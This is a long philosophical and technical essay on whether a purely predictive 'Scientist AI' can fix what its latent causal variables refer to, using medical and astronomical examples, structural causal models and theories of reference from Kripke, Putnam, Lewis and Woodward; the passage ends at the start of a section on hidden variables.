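# Whether a Predictor That Never Acts Can Fix What Its Causal Variables Refer To

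## The question and the concepts it needs

A Scientist AI is an AI system that would explain data and assign probabilities to statements, but take no actions to bring results about. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed it as a safer alternative to AI agents, which pursue goals in the world. Its explanations involve causes that nobody has measured directly. Researchers who study causality know that data a system receives passively may fit several different accounts of what the hidden causes are. It is therefore unclear whether a predictor that never acts can have causal variables that refer to definite things.

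Suppose a predictor is trained on a large collection of medical records containing temperatures, blood tests, prescriptions and doctors' notes. Many of these rise and fall together, and the predictor forecasts them better using a hidden variable that accounts for the pattern. The variable is labeled "inflammation", and the label seems right because high values go with swelling, pain, fever and the word itself in the notes. But swelling, pain and fever can also accompany an infection, or a doctor worried enough to order more tests. A variable that tracked infection, worry, or some blend of these with inflammation might forecast the records about as well. What makes the variable about inflammation rather than something that occurs with it?

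A doctor who asks what an anti-inflammatory drug will do to a fever is asking what happens when the inflammation changes but the infection does not. Records in which the two always change together may be of little help in answering this. Causal reference is the relation between a variable in a causal model and the quantity in the world whose causes and effects the variable is supposed to describe.

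### Seeing and doing

The standard tool for questions of this kind is the structural causal model, which specifies how each variable gets its value. *Causality and Generalizability* (Jakobsen, 2021) defines one as a list of assignments of the form X := f(direct causes of X, N), where f is the mechanism that produces X and N is random noise, independent of the noise in every other assignment. The model's causal graph has an arrow into each variable from each of its direct causes.

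Jakobsen works through a small linear example. With medical names in place of the letters, it reads:

- Infection := N₁
- Inflammation := a × Infection + N₂
- Fever := c × Infection + b × Inflammation + N₃

Each noise term has mean 0 and variance 1. Real physiology is much more complicated, but these three lines are enough to show the difference between observing a variable and intervening on it.

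Suppose a, b and c all equal 1. Someone who only observes patients, and compares those whose inflammation differs by one unit, will find that their fevers differ by 1.5 units on average. One unit comes from the inflammation itself. The other half unit comes from infection, because patients with more inflammation also tend to have more infection. If someone instead sets inflammation by lottery, the second line of the model no longer applies, the arrow from infection to inflammation disappears, and the average difference in fever is one unit. In general, the difference is b + ac/(1 + a²) when inflammation is only observed and b when it is set. If b were 0, so that inflammation had no effect on fever, the observed difference would still be half a unit.

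Researchers write P(y | x) for the probability of y after seeing x, and P(y | do(x)) for its probability after somebody makes x happen. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives the examples of what a symptom indicates about a disease, which is a question about seeing, and whether aspirin will cure a headache, which is a question about doing. A further level, imagining, covers questions such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped the headache.

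The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave do(X = x) its exact meaning. As *Intuitionistic j-Do-Calculus in Topos Causal Models* (2025) restates it, the operation replaces the assignment for X with the constant x and keeps every other function as it was. Keeping the other functions relies on an assumption Jakobsen calls autonomy, which is that the mechanisms of a system do not influence one another, so outside interference with one leaves the rest intact.

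### Hidden variables and identifiability

In the three-line example, the variables are given: infection, inflammation and fever. Most research on causality also starts with given variables, as *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) points out. But an AI system often has only low-level observations, such as pixels or the separate entries in a medical record, and has to discover the high-level causal variables behind them. This task is called causal representation learning. The variables it looks for are latent, which means they help explain the observations but don't appear as columns in the data.

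A feature of a causal model is identifiable if the distribution of the data, together with the stated assumptions, leaves only one possibility for it. The definition assumes unlimited data, and Jakobsen treats estimating the feature from a finite sample as a separate problem. Two models are equivalent with respect to the available data if they give the same probabilities to all of it. They may still predict different effects for a drug, and more data of the same kind cannot show which prediction is right. Hidden variables often leave a great many equivalent models. Assumptions can rule out the alternatives, but Jakobsen stresses that observational data cannot refute the causal assumptions used for this, so they rest on expert judgment.

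Theorems about latent variables usually establish slightly less than a unique answer. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) is typical. It assumes data from several settings, in each of which an unknown intervention has changed one or more hidden variables, and proves that under its modelling assumptions the data determine the hidden variables "up to scale and label permutation". The ambiguity of scale is harmless because doubling every value of a hidden variable and halving its effect per unit changes no prediction, much as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change how hot a patient is. Label permutation means that the variables are numbered arbitrarily. This doesn't matter mathematically, but it is a problem for someone who wants to ask a question in English about inflammation, because nothing in the theorem determines which variable is inflammation.

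### The Scientist AI design

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) described the Scientist AI as a world model that generates causal theories to explain the data and an inference machine that answers questions by averaging over those theories. They wanted it to help human scientists, check the actions that AI agents propose, and support research on building more capable AI safely. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio writes that it is trained in the spirit of scientific explanation rather than to pursue goals or imitate people.

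*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gave the mathematical version a year later. Each variable the predictor handles is named by a true-or-false statement in ordinary language, mathematics or code, such as "This patient's knee was inflamed on 3 March". The design starts from a broad prior P₀ over causal models, for example one that favours short descriptions, and a fixed dataset Dₙ of n records. Updating the prior on the records gives the Bayesian posterior, Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ). The predictor takes a question y in a context x and returns an estimate of Pₙ(y | x). Training minimises a measure of disagreement between the predictor and the posterior, which reaches zero only when they agree on every question.

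Before training, a sorting step labels direct measurements, program outputs and proofs as factual observations. It labels nearly everything else as a communication act, a record that a named source said something at a certain time, which leaves open whether the statement is true. A doctor's note that reads "inflamed" therefore enters the data as the fact that the doctor wrote it. Bengio and colleagues specify what this step must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it.

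A second learned component, the Explainer, proposes latent statements in natural language that might help to explain the answer to a question, and the predictor assigns them probabilities. If the data include a record of somebody claiming x, the Explainer must include "x is true" among its proposals. The reference problem therefore differs from the one in the theorems, where a hidden variable has no name until somebody labels it. In a Scientist AI the variable is already a sentence, and the question is whether its probabilities behave as they should if the sentence meant what it appears to mean. Bengio and colleagues grant that competence with language does not guarantee this. They rely on semantic anchoring, the claim that a named latent variable gets its meaning from all the observations, paraphrases, measurements and reports it has to explain together.

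The design's safety rationale rests on the rule that nothing in training may reward, penalise or select a predictor because of the effects of its answers. The design models a released prediction as an intervention on the world. People may later observe the effects of that prediction, but those observations can be used only as part of a larger dataset for a later training run.

Choosing a posterior as the target also matters for reference. Suppose two causal models give identical probabilities to everything in Dₙ. Bayes' rule then multiplies their prior probabilities by the same number, so the odds between them are the same after training as before. If a predictor matched its target, its answers would reflect this uncertainty rather than arbitrarily favor one model. This is a virtue, but it still leaves uncertain whether a variable tracks inflammation.

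### Four things that may need fixing

A hidden variable can fall short in several ways, and a method that cures one may do nothing for the others.

The variable may stand for the wrong quantity, or for no single quantity. If it blends infection with inflammation, an antibiotic and an anti-inflammatory drug might lower it by the same amount but affect the patient quite differently. Setting the variable to a given value then has no definite effect, because the result depends on which of the two changed.

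The direction of the causal arrows may also be undetermined. A model can contain the right two quantities, say inflammation and poor sleep, without specifying which causes the other. This ambiguity is sometimes harmless. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a person's mass in kilograms and the same mass in pounds. Their framework does not distinguish a model in which the first causes the second from one in which the second causes the first, but this makes no practical difference because nobody can change one without changing the other. The direction does matter for sleep and inflammation, because a loud neighbour can disrupt someone's sleep without directly affecting their inflammation.

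The strength of the effects is a separate question. If records include inflammation and fever but no trace of infection, a reader could know that inflammation raises fever but be unable to tell how much of the 1.5 units it causes. For a hidden variable, the strength also depends on the units, which is why the theorems allow rescaling.

Finally, the name may be attached to the wrong variable. Suppose a model has one variable that tracks infection and another that tracks inflammation, with all the arrows and strengths correct but the two labels swapped. The swap doesn't change its forecasts of one measurement from the others. But each unit of infection raises fever by c directly and by a × b through inflammation, a total of 2 units when the coefficients equal 1. Someone who asked in words how far fever falls for each unit of inflammation a drug removes would get the answer 2, which is the effect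 of infection, when the correct answer is 1.

### Four kinds of data

How much of this a learner can settle depends on its data. Whether the learner must act is often confused with whether the data must contain the results of an intervention, by anyone or anything. Hauser and Bühlmann (2012), in *Two Optimal Strategies for Active Learning of Causal Models from Interventional Data*, describe observational data as "passively observed data from the undisturbed system", and note that such data in general leave the direction of the arrows open. The direction is left open because the system is undisturbed, and an entirely passive learner can still have data from a system that somebody has disturbed.

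Strictly speaking, observational data come from one unchanging process. Records from a single hospital with the same routines and the same mix of patients would approximate this. The hospital's doctors prescribe drugs, but they do so in response to how ill each patient is, so the prescriptions are part of the process rather than interventions on it.

Data from changing environments are collected in settings where some of the mechanisms differ, such as several hospitals, or one hospital before and after a new guideline. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) proves that such differences can reveal hidden variables and the causal relations among them, provided that the mechanisms change enough between environments and the way the hidden variables generate the observations stays the same. The proof does not require interventions that target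 one variable at a time. The changes also need not be deliberate, so a bad flu season might serve as well as a new policy. Researchers also use other kinds of variation, and *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) mentions order in time, paired observations from before and after an intervention, and several views of the same thing.

Experimental records contain the results of interventions that somebody else made. A randomised drug trial is an intervention in Jakobsen's sense, because chance, rather than the patient's condition, determines who gets the drug. A predictor that receives the results has interventional data, even though it took no part in the trial. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, make the same point about language models: interventional data in a scientific paper are still interventional for someone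 who only reads the paper. Their own agents ran experiments after training, but the point about records does not depend on that.

A learner collecting data from its own interventions picks a change, makes it and records what follows. Only this last kind of data requires the learner to act. Acting lets the learner choose experiments that bear on its own uncertainty and gives it first-hand information about what it did. Lampinen and colleagues say that active learning can be substantially more effective or efficient than passive learning. Identifiability, however, depends on the distribution of the data and on the assumptions. It doesn't depend on who intervenes, provided the learner has the same information about which variable was changed.

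The Scientist AI design rules out the learner's own interventions. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues limited its "actions" to computing probabilities and described its training as work on a static dataset with no feedback loop to the outside world. They did not exclude the other three kinds of data. They relied on shifts that interventions cause in the data to favour theories that keep separate causes separate, and in the 2026 version the dataset is expected to include observations from medical studies and replicated experimental measurements. Experiments can still target the system's own uncertainty if humans carry them out. In the 2025 plan, a further network proposes experiments that would help decide between the competing theories, humans perform or simulate them, and the results are added to the data for another round. For the medical predictor, that might mean a trial of a drug that lowers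 inflammation without affecting infection, if doctors have such a drug and are willing to run the trial.

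## Choosing a standard for what a variable refers to

Whether a drug trial would tie the predictor's variable to inflammation depends on what it takes for anything to refer. Philosophers have mostly debated this for names and scientific terms, but their answers carry over fairly directly to a Scientist AI, because its variables are sentences. Some philosophers trace reference to a word's history, and others to its role in a theory. Those who write about causes, or about whether unobservable things are real, often stress what people can do with a thing instead. Their arguments most seriously challenge the claim that a learner that never acts can fix what its variables refer to.

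### A word's history

Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*, from lectures he gave in January 1970, argues against the theory that a name refers to whatever fits most of what the speaker believes about its bearer. One of his examples is the prophet Jonah. Biblical scholars generally hold that Jonah was a real person but that the story of the fish and the journey to Nineveh is legend. If "Jonah" referred to whoever did most of what the Bible relates, these scholars would be contradicting themselves, and they aren't.

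In Kripke's alternative picture, someone first attaches a name to a thing by pointing at it or describing it, and other people pass the name on. The handout *Kripke's theory of reference* quotes his example of someone who heard the physicist Richard Feynman's name in the marketplace. That person can refer to Feynman without being able to single him out or remember who mentioned him, because a chain of communication leads back to Feynman.

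Hilary Putnam gave a related account of words for kinds of thing in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). Many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech, but they still refer to elms when they say "elm", because they defer to people who can. Putnam also imagined a planet, Twin Earth, whose rivers contain a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different composition, XYZ. Before either planet had chemistry, people on both believed the same things about what they called "water". The word still referred to H₂O on one planet and XYZ on the other, because each community had been talking about the liquid on its own planet.

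None of these speakers has to act on the thing they name, which is encouraging for a predictor that learns from human text. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) consider whether such a system can join the chain. They imagine a student, Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is a sentence wrongly crediting him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, so he refers to Peano. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would not have said anything. Mandelkern and Linzen think a language model is closer to Luke than to the ants because the words in its training text have histories of use, whether or not the model can identify those histories. They consider this plausible but don't claim to have proved it.

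Kripke's account is hard to apply here because it requires whoever receives a name to intend to use it with the same reference as the person who passed it on. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that the account needs this intention, and *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues the same. Putnam had a similar requirement, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention can be minimal, since small children refer successfully without any explicit thoughts about speech communities. They leave open whether a language model has even a minimal intention. Koch (2025), in *Babbling stochastic parrots?*, is more confident that Kripke's theory covers language models, but Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls Koch's strategy needlessly controversial.

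Kripke's requirement of an intention to conform to other people's usage is awkward for the Scientist AI, because its designers want it to have no aims, and such an intention is an aim of sorts. The designers may be able to supply the intention themselves. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a language model's names belong to human chains of communication, but defends a derivative kind of reference based on design intention. Developers who stipulate that a predictor's variables are ordinary English sentences, to be read as doctors would read them, seem to have the required intention.

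Ostertag has a second objection, which I think is harder to meet with a stipulation.

Every sample of water in the history of the word "water" also contained oxygen. The chain therefore leads back to oxygen as well as to H₂O, and something else must explain why the word refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. Ostertag considers deference to chemists as a possible explanation, since they don't apply the word to pure oxygen. But chemists' usage varies with the task. Water for a warm bath need only be mostly H₂O, while a study sensitive to isotopes requires a more exact standard. "Inflammation" has the same problem. The joints that doctors have called inflamed were usually also swollen and warm, so the word's history includes swelling and warmth as well as inflammation.

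Even where the chain determines what the predictor's words refer to, the predictor's users need more than that. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) points out that a speaker in such a chain can be radically wrong about the thing she refers to, as Luke is about Peano. By the historical standard, the predictor that has the labels "infection" and "inflammation" swapped still refers to inflammation when it uses the word "inflammation", and merely has false beliefs about it. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) warns that an appeal to history alone can make reference look too thin. For causal questions it clearly does, because human usage can determine which quantity a sentence is about while the probabilities attached to the sentence may still behave like those of another quantity.

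### A role in a theory

Semantic anchoring, the Scientist AI designers' account, is closer to the idea that a term refers to whatever fills its role in a theory. An objection to the purest form of this idea was raised nearly a century ago against Bertrand Russell's view in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927). Russell argued that people can know only the structure of the unperceived world, meaning how its parts are related, and nothing of what the parts or relations are like in themselves.

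The mathematician Max Newman (1928) showed in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* that saying some relation or other gives the world a certain structure says only that the world contains enough things. He explained structure with a group of people, some of whom know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two who are acquainted, the drawing has the same structure as the group. We can give that structure to any other collection with the same number of members, such as a drawer of spoons, by assigning one spoon to each dot in any order and counting two spoons as related whenever a line joins their dots.

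To answer the objection that the relation between the spoons is made up, Newman considered four objects, a, α, β and γ, and a relation that holds only between a and each of the others. This relation looks like a mere list of pairs, but it is also the genuine, though trivial, relation of being denoted by letters of different alphabets. Newman thought that requiring an important relation would not help, because he saw no way to judge the importance of relations when all we know about them is which objects they hold between. He concluded that Russell had to allow direct knowledge of at least one relation between unperceived events, which he called "causal proximity".

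Putnam (1977), in *Realism and Reason*, applied a similar construction to language as a whole. He showed that for an ideal theory that passes every test, some way of matching its words to pieces of the world always makes it true, provided the world has enough pieces. The simplest version of the argument only shuffles the referents. Suppose that of three patients, Ann is inflamed and feverish, Ben is only feverish, and Cal is neither.

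| Word | Usual referent | Permuted referent |
|---|---|---|
| "Ann" | Ann | Ben |
| "Ben" | Ben | Cal |
| "Cal" | Cal | Ann |
| "inflamed" | Ann | Ben |
| "feverish" | Ann and Ben | Ben and Cal |

"Ann is inflamed" remains true on the permuted reading, because "Ann" now refers to Ben and "inflamed" now applies to Ben. "Ben is feverish but not inflamed" is now about Cal and is also true, as is "everyone who is inflamed is feverish". Yet "inflamed" on this reading applies only to Ben, who has no inflammation. The same method works with any one-to-one shuffle π. Each name refers to π of its old referent, each predicate applies to π of the things it used to apply to, and relations shift in the same way, pair by pair.

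Putnam anticipated the reply that "inflamed" is causally connected to inflamed people and not to Ben. He answered that "causes" is also a word, and that what it refers to is just as puzzling.

Experiments would not help either. If the records include "a drug lowered Ann's inflammation and her fever fell", the shuffle preserves the truth of that sentence and of the notes by the doctor who gave the drug. So if Putnam's argument works, it applies equally to people who act, and it is not a reason to doubt the predictor in particular.

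Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, found the conclusion so incredible that he thought one of the premises had to be wrong. He accepted that a theory can introduce a few new terms. A detective who describes what Jack the Ripper did gives the name a referent if someone fits the description, and a rough fit is often enough. This works because the detective's other words already refer. The problem arises when every word in the language is supposed to get its referent this way at once, which Lewis called global descriptivism.

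The Scientist AI's position is somewhat different because instruments connect its temperature readings to the world. A hidden variable that has to explain those readings is more like the detective's new name. But a smaller version of Newman's problem remains, because even with the readings held fixed, someone could interpret the hidden terms in many strange ways that make the theory true.

Lewis's remedy was a constraint on reference that comes from the world. Some things and classes are more eligible to be referents than others because their boundaries follow real similarities and differences. His example of a poor candidate is the object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. The right interpretation best balances making the theory true with choosing eligible referents. Putnam could respond that this constraint is just more theory, open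 to reinterpretation like everything else. Lewis replied that the referents have to *be* eligible, and that it isn't enough for a theory of eligibility to come out true under some reading. Van Fraassen (1997) notes in *Putnam's Paradox* that this solution assumes that classes are real and divide into natural and arbitrary ones.

For someone who accepts that some quantities are more natural than others, Lewis's constraint is useful but limited. It counts against a variable equal to 40% infection plus 60% inflammation, because that mixture is less natural than either ingredient. But infection and inflammation are both natural quantities, so the constraint cannot show that someone has swapped them. Detecting a swap requires looking at their different causes and effects. (The theorems of causal representation learning leave a similar but milder ambiguity, since they allow relabelling.) The constraint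 applies whether or not the learner acts. A prior that favours short descriptions may even push a predictor towards natural quantities, as long as the language it uses for its theories has short expressions for them.

### What people can do with a thing

The philosopher Ian Hacking said he became a scientific realist after a friend told him about an experiment in which physicists looked for fractional electric charges on a ball of niobium. They adjusted the ball's charge by spraying it with electrons or positrons. Hacking decided that electrons and positrons are real if people can spray them. In *Experimentation and scientific realism*, he called such entities "instruments not for thinking but for doing".

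Hacking's argument is about which things exist, but it bears on reference. If physicists can use electrons to change the charge on a ball, the word "electron" refers to something definite, even while theories of the electron change. Hacking had not sprayed electrons himself; he heard about the experiment from someone who knew it. A predictor that reads laboratory reports is in much the same position, so the argument may not exclude it, even though it has never manipulated anything.

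In *Extragalactic Reality*, Hacking (1989) granted that his argument does not apply to things outside our galaxy, because nobody can manipulate them, and that there might be other grounds for believing in them. He nevertheless argued for antirealism in astrophysics, using gravitational lensing, in which a massive object bends the light of something behind it, as his case study. *How theory laden are observations of black holes* quotes him complaining that astronomers have better technology than the ancients but still use the same method of observing the heavenly bodies and constructing models. A predictor that had only observational data would be limited to that method for everything, not just astronomical objects.

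The philosopher of science Dudley Shapere replied that neither Hacking's scientific arguments nor his philosophical doctrines lead to antirealism, and he offered a realist interpretation of lensing. Sandell (2010) went further in *Astronomy and Experimentation*, arguing that astronomers do experiment, even by Hacking's own account of experiments. Shapere's conclusion seems right whether or not Sandell's is, because being unable to manipulate an object removes one good reason to believe in it but is not a reason to disbelieve in it.

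Agency theories of causation raise a deeper problem, because they concern what the word "cause" means. Looking back on a 1993 paper he wrote with Peter Menzies, Price says they held that ordinary notions of cause and effect are essentially connected with our ability to intervene as agents. He counts the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright among their predecessors. If these theories are right, a system that has never acted might not have our concept of a cause, however good its data.

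The view has trouble with causes that nobody can control. Slipping continental plates cause earthquakes, though no one can make them slip. Popa argues in *Causation in Contemporary Perspective* that von Wright dealt with such causes through counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if things were different. According to Popa, this puts von Wright closer to later theories that don't require an agent.

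In *Bringing About the Past*, Dummett (1964) had already asked what a pure observer could understand. He imagined us as intelligent trees, able to watch events and talk to one another but not to intervene. He then had the trees watch a world that runs backwards, in which an apple rolls along the ground, gathers speed, leaps into the air and attaches itself to a bough. The trees would have great difficulty explaining these events by earlier ones and would do better to explain them by later ones. So even a tree could notice that causes in our world come before their effects.

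Dummett believed that people could arrive at causal beliefs only by starting from cases in which the cause is their own voluntary action. He was inclined to give the trees "some kind of concept of cause", though he thought it would differ from ours. Price takes this suggestion seriously in *The Practical Arrow* and asks whether causal thinking might be independent of agency after all, contrary to what he and Menzies had written.

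Unlike Dummett's trees, which can talk only to other trees, the predictor is trained on what agents have written about their actions. If the ordinary concept of cause did begin with human action, the people who wrote the training data already had it. A tree that could read a gardener's notes might similarly learn what pruning does without ever pruning anything.

James Woodward's interventionism defines causation without referring to an agent. Roughly, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* argues that free action cannot play the central role older theories gave it. It describes an intervention as a suitable causal process from outside the system, with no essential connection to human beings. A burst pipe that cuts off one ward's water could therefore be an intervention, while a doctor's deliberate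 choice of drug might not be. Which real actions qualify is a separate and difficult question.

This separates what a causal claim means from how anyone comes to know it. "Inflammation raises fever" is a claim about what would happen if something changed the inflammation alone. The claim can be true even if nothing ever changes the inflammation alone, and a learner that never acts can have evidence for it. Among the views that stress manipulation, only a strict agency theory would rule out the predictor in advance.

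### Neptune and Vulcan

Two cases from nineteenth-century astronomy make a good test because nobody moved a planet in either. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to explain why Uranus was straying from its predicted path. In September 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found Neptune about a degree from the calculated position. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the episode to show that a variable is latent only relative to an observer. Neptune had been latent for every astronomer and became observable for Galle once he had the telescope.

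Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, by an amount now estimated at about 43 arcseconds per century. In 1859 Le Verrier used the same method and proposed one or more bodies closer to the Sun. An amateur astronomer reported seeing such a planet cross the Sun's face, and it became known as Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for decades, often during eclipses. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the discrepancy without any planet.

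A reader at the end of a historical chain cannot use it to distinguish the two cases. Kripke allowed a name to start from a description, and both planet names started that way. Someone reading astronomy in 1870 would have found both names in use by people who intended to talk about planets, although only one of the chains leads back to a planet.

Lewis's version of the structural account does better. Neptune filled its role imperfectly, since Le Verrier had put its average distance from the Sun at about 36 times the Earth's and the true figure is about 30. But it was a planet, it was close to where he had predicted, and it was disturbing Uranus. No eligible object comes close to filling Vulcan's role. Without the demand for eligible referents, some contrived object would fill it, and the theory of Vulcan would have been true.

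If a word had a definite referent only after someone had manipulated the thing it names, "Neptune" would probably have lacked one for its first 143 years. The first people to use the planet for anything were probably the engineers of NASA's Voyager 2 spacecraft, who let Neptune's gravity bend the spacecraft's path towards the moon Triton in August 1989. It is hard to believe that the word had no definite referent before then.

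Woodward's account has no such difficulty with Neptune. Nothing could shift Neptune's orbit in 1846, but it was still true that Uranus would have moved differently if something had. The same account shows what was right about Vulcan. Le Verrier could have defined a variable for the total mass of any planets inside Mercury's orbit, and Newton's law would have given a good estimate of how a positive mass there would affect Mercury. That causal claim was sound, even though the variable's value was zero. The distinction matters for a Scientist AI because "There is a planet inside Mercury's orbit" is meaningful, even though a good predictor would give it a low probability.

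Astronomers could not tell from Mercury's motion alone whether a hidden planet was pulling on it or Newton's law was wrong. Further searches counted against the planet, and general relativity later explained the motion without it. Someone had to decide where to point the telescopes, but that didn't have to be the person who did the calculations. In the case of Neptune, Le Verrier calculated the planet's position in Paris and Galle searched for it in Berlin.

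A reasonable standard for the predictor combines parts of these accounts. The developers stipulate that the variables are English sentences, so human usage determines which quantity a sentence is about. The variable is tied to that quantity if the predictor's answers match what would happen under possible interventions on the quantity, whether or not anyone performs them. If the theory fits several quantities equally well, the most natural one is the better candidate. The predictor with the swapped labels fails this standard because its word "inflammation" refers to inflammation, but its answers describe the effects of infection.

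## Working out what observational data leave open

To meet this standard, a predictor needs data and assumptions that together determine what would happen under interventions. An example with just two variables shows why this is hardest with observational data.

### Two models that fit the same records

Suppose each patient's record contains two scores, A for inflammation and B for poor sleep. Across patients, the scores are jointly normal with mean 0. A has variance 1, B has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) use these numbers in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, in a dialogue whose first speaker has measured two quantities and cannot tell which causes the other.

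In one model, inflammation causes poor sleep:

- A := N₁, where N₁ has variance 1
- B := A + N₂, where N₂ has variance 1

In the other, poor sleep causes inflammation:

- B := M₁, where M₁ has variance 2
- A := B/2 + M₂, where M₂ has variance 1/2

The noise terms are normal with mean 0, and the two terms within each model are independent. In the first model, A has variance 1, B has variance 1 + 1 = 2, and their covariance equals the variance of A, which is 1. In the second, B has variance 2, A has variance 2/4 + 1/2 = 1, and their covariance is half the variance of B, or 2/2 = 1. Means, variances and covariances determine a normal distribution, so both models give the same joint distribution.

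The two models give different results when somebody sets one of the scores. In the first, do(B = 5) replaces the equation for B and leaves A unchanged, with a mean of 0. In the second, half of B's value still goes into A, so A's mean becomes 2.5.

| Question | A causes B | B causes A |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of A among patients seen to have B = 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Mean of A after do(B = 5) | 0 | 2.5 |
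| Mean of B among patients seen to have A = 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean of B after do(A = 2) | 2 | 0 |

More records don't help distinguish the two models. In the first model, the probability density for a patient with scores a and b is 1/(2π) times exp(−½[a² + (b − a)²]). In the second, it is 1/(2π) times exp(−½[b²/2 + 2(a − b/2)²]). Both brackets expand to 2a² − 2ab + b², so the likelihood ratio between the models is 1 for every patient and for datasets of any size. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds therefore equal the prior odds.

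A better training objective doesn't help either. A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. The score depends only on the forecast and the outcome, so these two models get the same score because they always make the same forecast.

The two models also remain tied if the predictor has to learn the slopes and variances, because every choice of values in one model has a counterpart in the other with the same joint distribution. A prior over the values may favour one direction, but if the prior is smooth, this advantage levels off as the records accumulate.

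A predictor that matches the posterior and starts from even odds will give 1.25 as the mean of A after do(B = 5), a value that neither model gives. Since a Scientist AI works with true-or-false statements, a user would more likely ask whether a patient's A would exceed 2 if somebody set B to 5. The first model gives a probability of about 2% and the second about 76%, so the predictor would give 39%. That figure accurately summarizes its uncertainty, but if one of the two models is right, a doctor who set B to 5 in many patients would find that close to 2% or close to 76% of them had an A above 2, not 39%.

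Other models fit the same records. Inflammation and poor sleep might affect each other, with A := B/4 + noise and B := 2A/3 + noise, where the noise variances are 5/8 and 10/9. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) shows that setting B breaks the loop in models of this kind. The mean of A is then exactly 1.25. The predictor's answer would be right in that case, but only by luck, because it would have averaged two wrong models. Loops with other strengths also fit the records, and they give every mean of A between 0 and 2.5.

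A hidden common cause can also produce the same joint distribution. Let H be an unrecorded variable with variance 1, and let A := 0.8H + noise and B := 1.25H + noise, with noise variances 0.36 and 0.4375. In this model, setting either score has no effect on the other.

### More variables

A third variable sometimes settles the direction of causation. Suppose the records also include street noise. If noise and inflammation both cause poor sleep, they are independent across all patients. Among patients who sleep equally badly, however, they are correlated, because something else, such as inflammation, is probably keeping those on quiet streets awake. If poor sleep caused inflammation instead, noise would raise inflammation by keeping people awake, and the two would be correlated across all patients.

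Two causal graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences of this sort. Verma and Pearl proved in 1990 that graphs are equivalent when they join the same pairs of variables and agree on every place where two unjoined causes share an effect. The street-noise graph has such a place, but Ni's example, in which X causes Y and Y causes W, does not. Reversing both arrows, or making Y the cause of both X and W, leaves every independence unchanged. But in the original graph, raising X by one unit changes W by the product of X's effect on Y and Y's effect on W, while in the other two graphs it has no effect on W.

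Inferring causal arrows from independences requires assuming faithfulness, meaning that no independence results from effects cancelling out. In the earlier model of infection, inflammation and fever, infection raises fever by a × b through inflammation. If infection also lowered fever directly by the same amount, the two would be uncorrelated in the records. Such an exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence if the effect strengths were chosen at random, but less of one in a body that regulates its own temperature. Ni notes that even near-cancellations are enough to cause errors in finite samples.

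The tie between A and B is typical. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves the causal hierarchy theorem, which concerns the levels of seeing, doing and imagining. For almost all structural causal models, complete knowledge at one level leaves something undetermined at the next. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have measure zero, as *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) formally states, so a model drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of being one. From seeing to doing, there are no exceptions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) proves that without further assumptions an observational distribution never determines all the interventional ones.

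Observational data can still give partial answers. Suppose 60% of patients sleep badly, and 45% of all patients both sleep badly and have inflammation. If somebody made everyone sleep badly, nothing would change for the 60% who already do, so at least 45% of all patients would have inflammation. Anywhere from none to all of the other 40% might have it too, so the true figure lies between 45% and 85%, whichever way the causal arrows point.

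In the worst case, observational data leave out a great deal of information about the effects of interventions. Emadi (2026), in *The Causal Description Gap*, constructs systems that we can picture as a coin, ten switches and ten lamps. Each switch copies the coin. A lamp is on if the coin is heads and every switch wired to it is on. Whatever the wiring, an observer sees everything on half the time and everything off the other half. Forcing one switch off would put out the lamps wired to it and leave the others following the coin. There are 100 possible wires, so 2¹⁰⁰ wirings fit the same observations. If the wiring were chosen at random, a method that only observes would have at most a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of working out the effects of the switches. Few real systems copy a coin without error, and Emadi shows that the missing information shrinks to a constant if the noise terms are independent,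 every combination of values is possible and the learner already knows the graph.

Some researchers hope that scale will solve the problem. In their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues (2024) propose that the internal representations of AI models grow more alike as the models and their datasets get larger, and converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, replies that worlds can match in every observation and still differ under intervention. Two very large predictors trained on A and B alone could agree perfectly and both answer 1.25. Thomas seems right about purely observational data, but language models' training text also contains reports of experiments.

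### Hidden variables

In these examples, the records contain every variable of interest except the common cause H. When the records don't contain the variables of interest, a learner may also get the variables themselves wrong.

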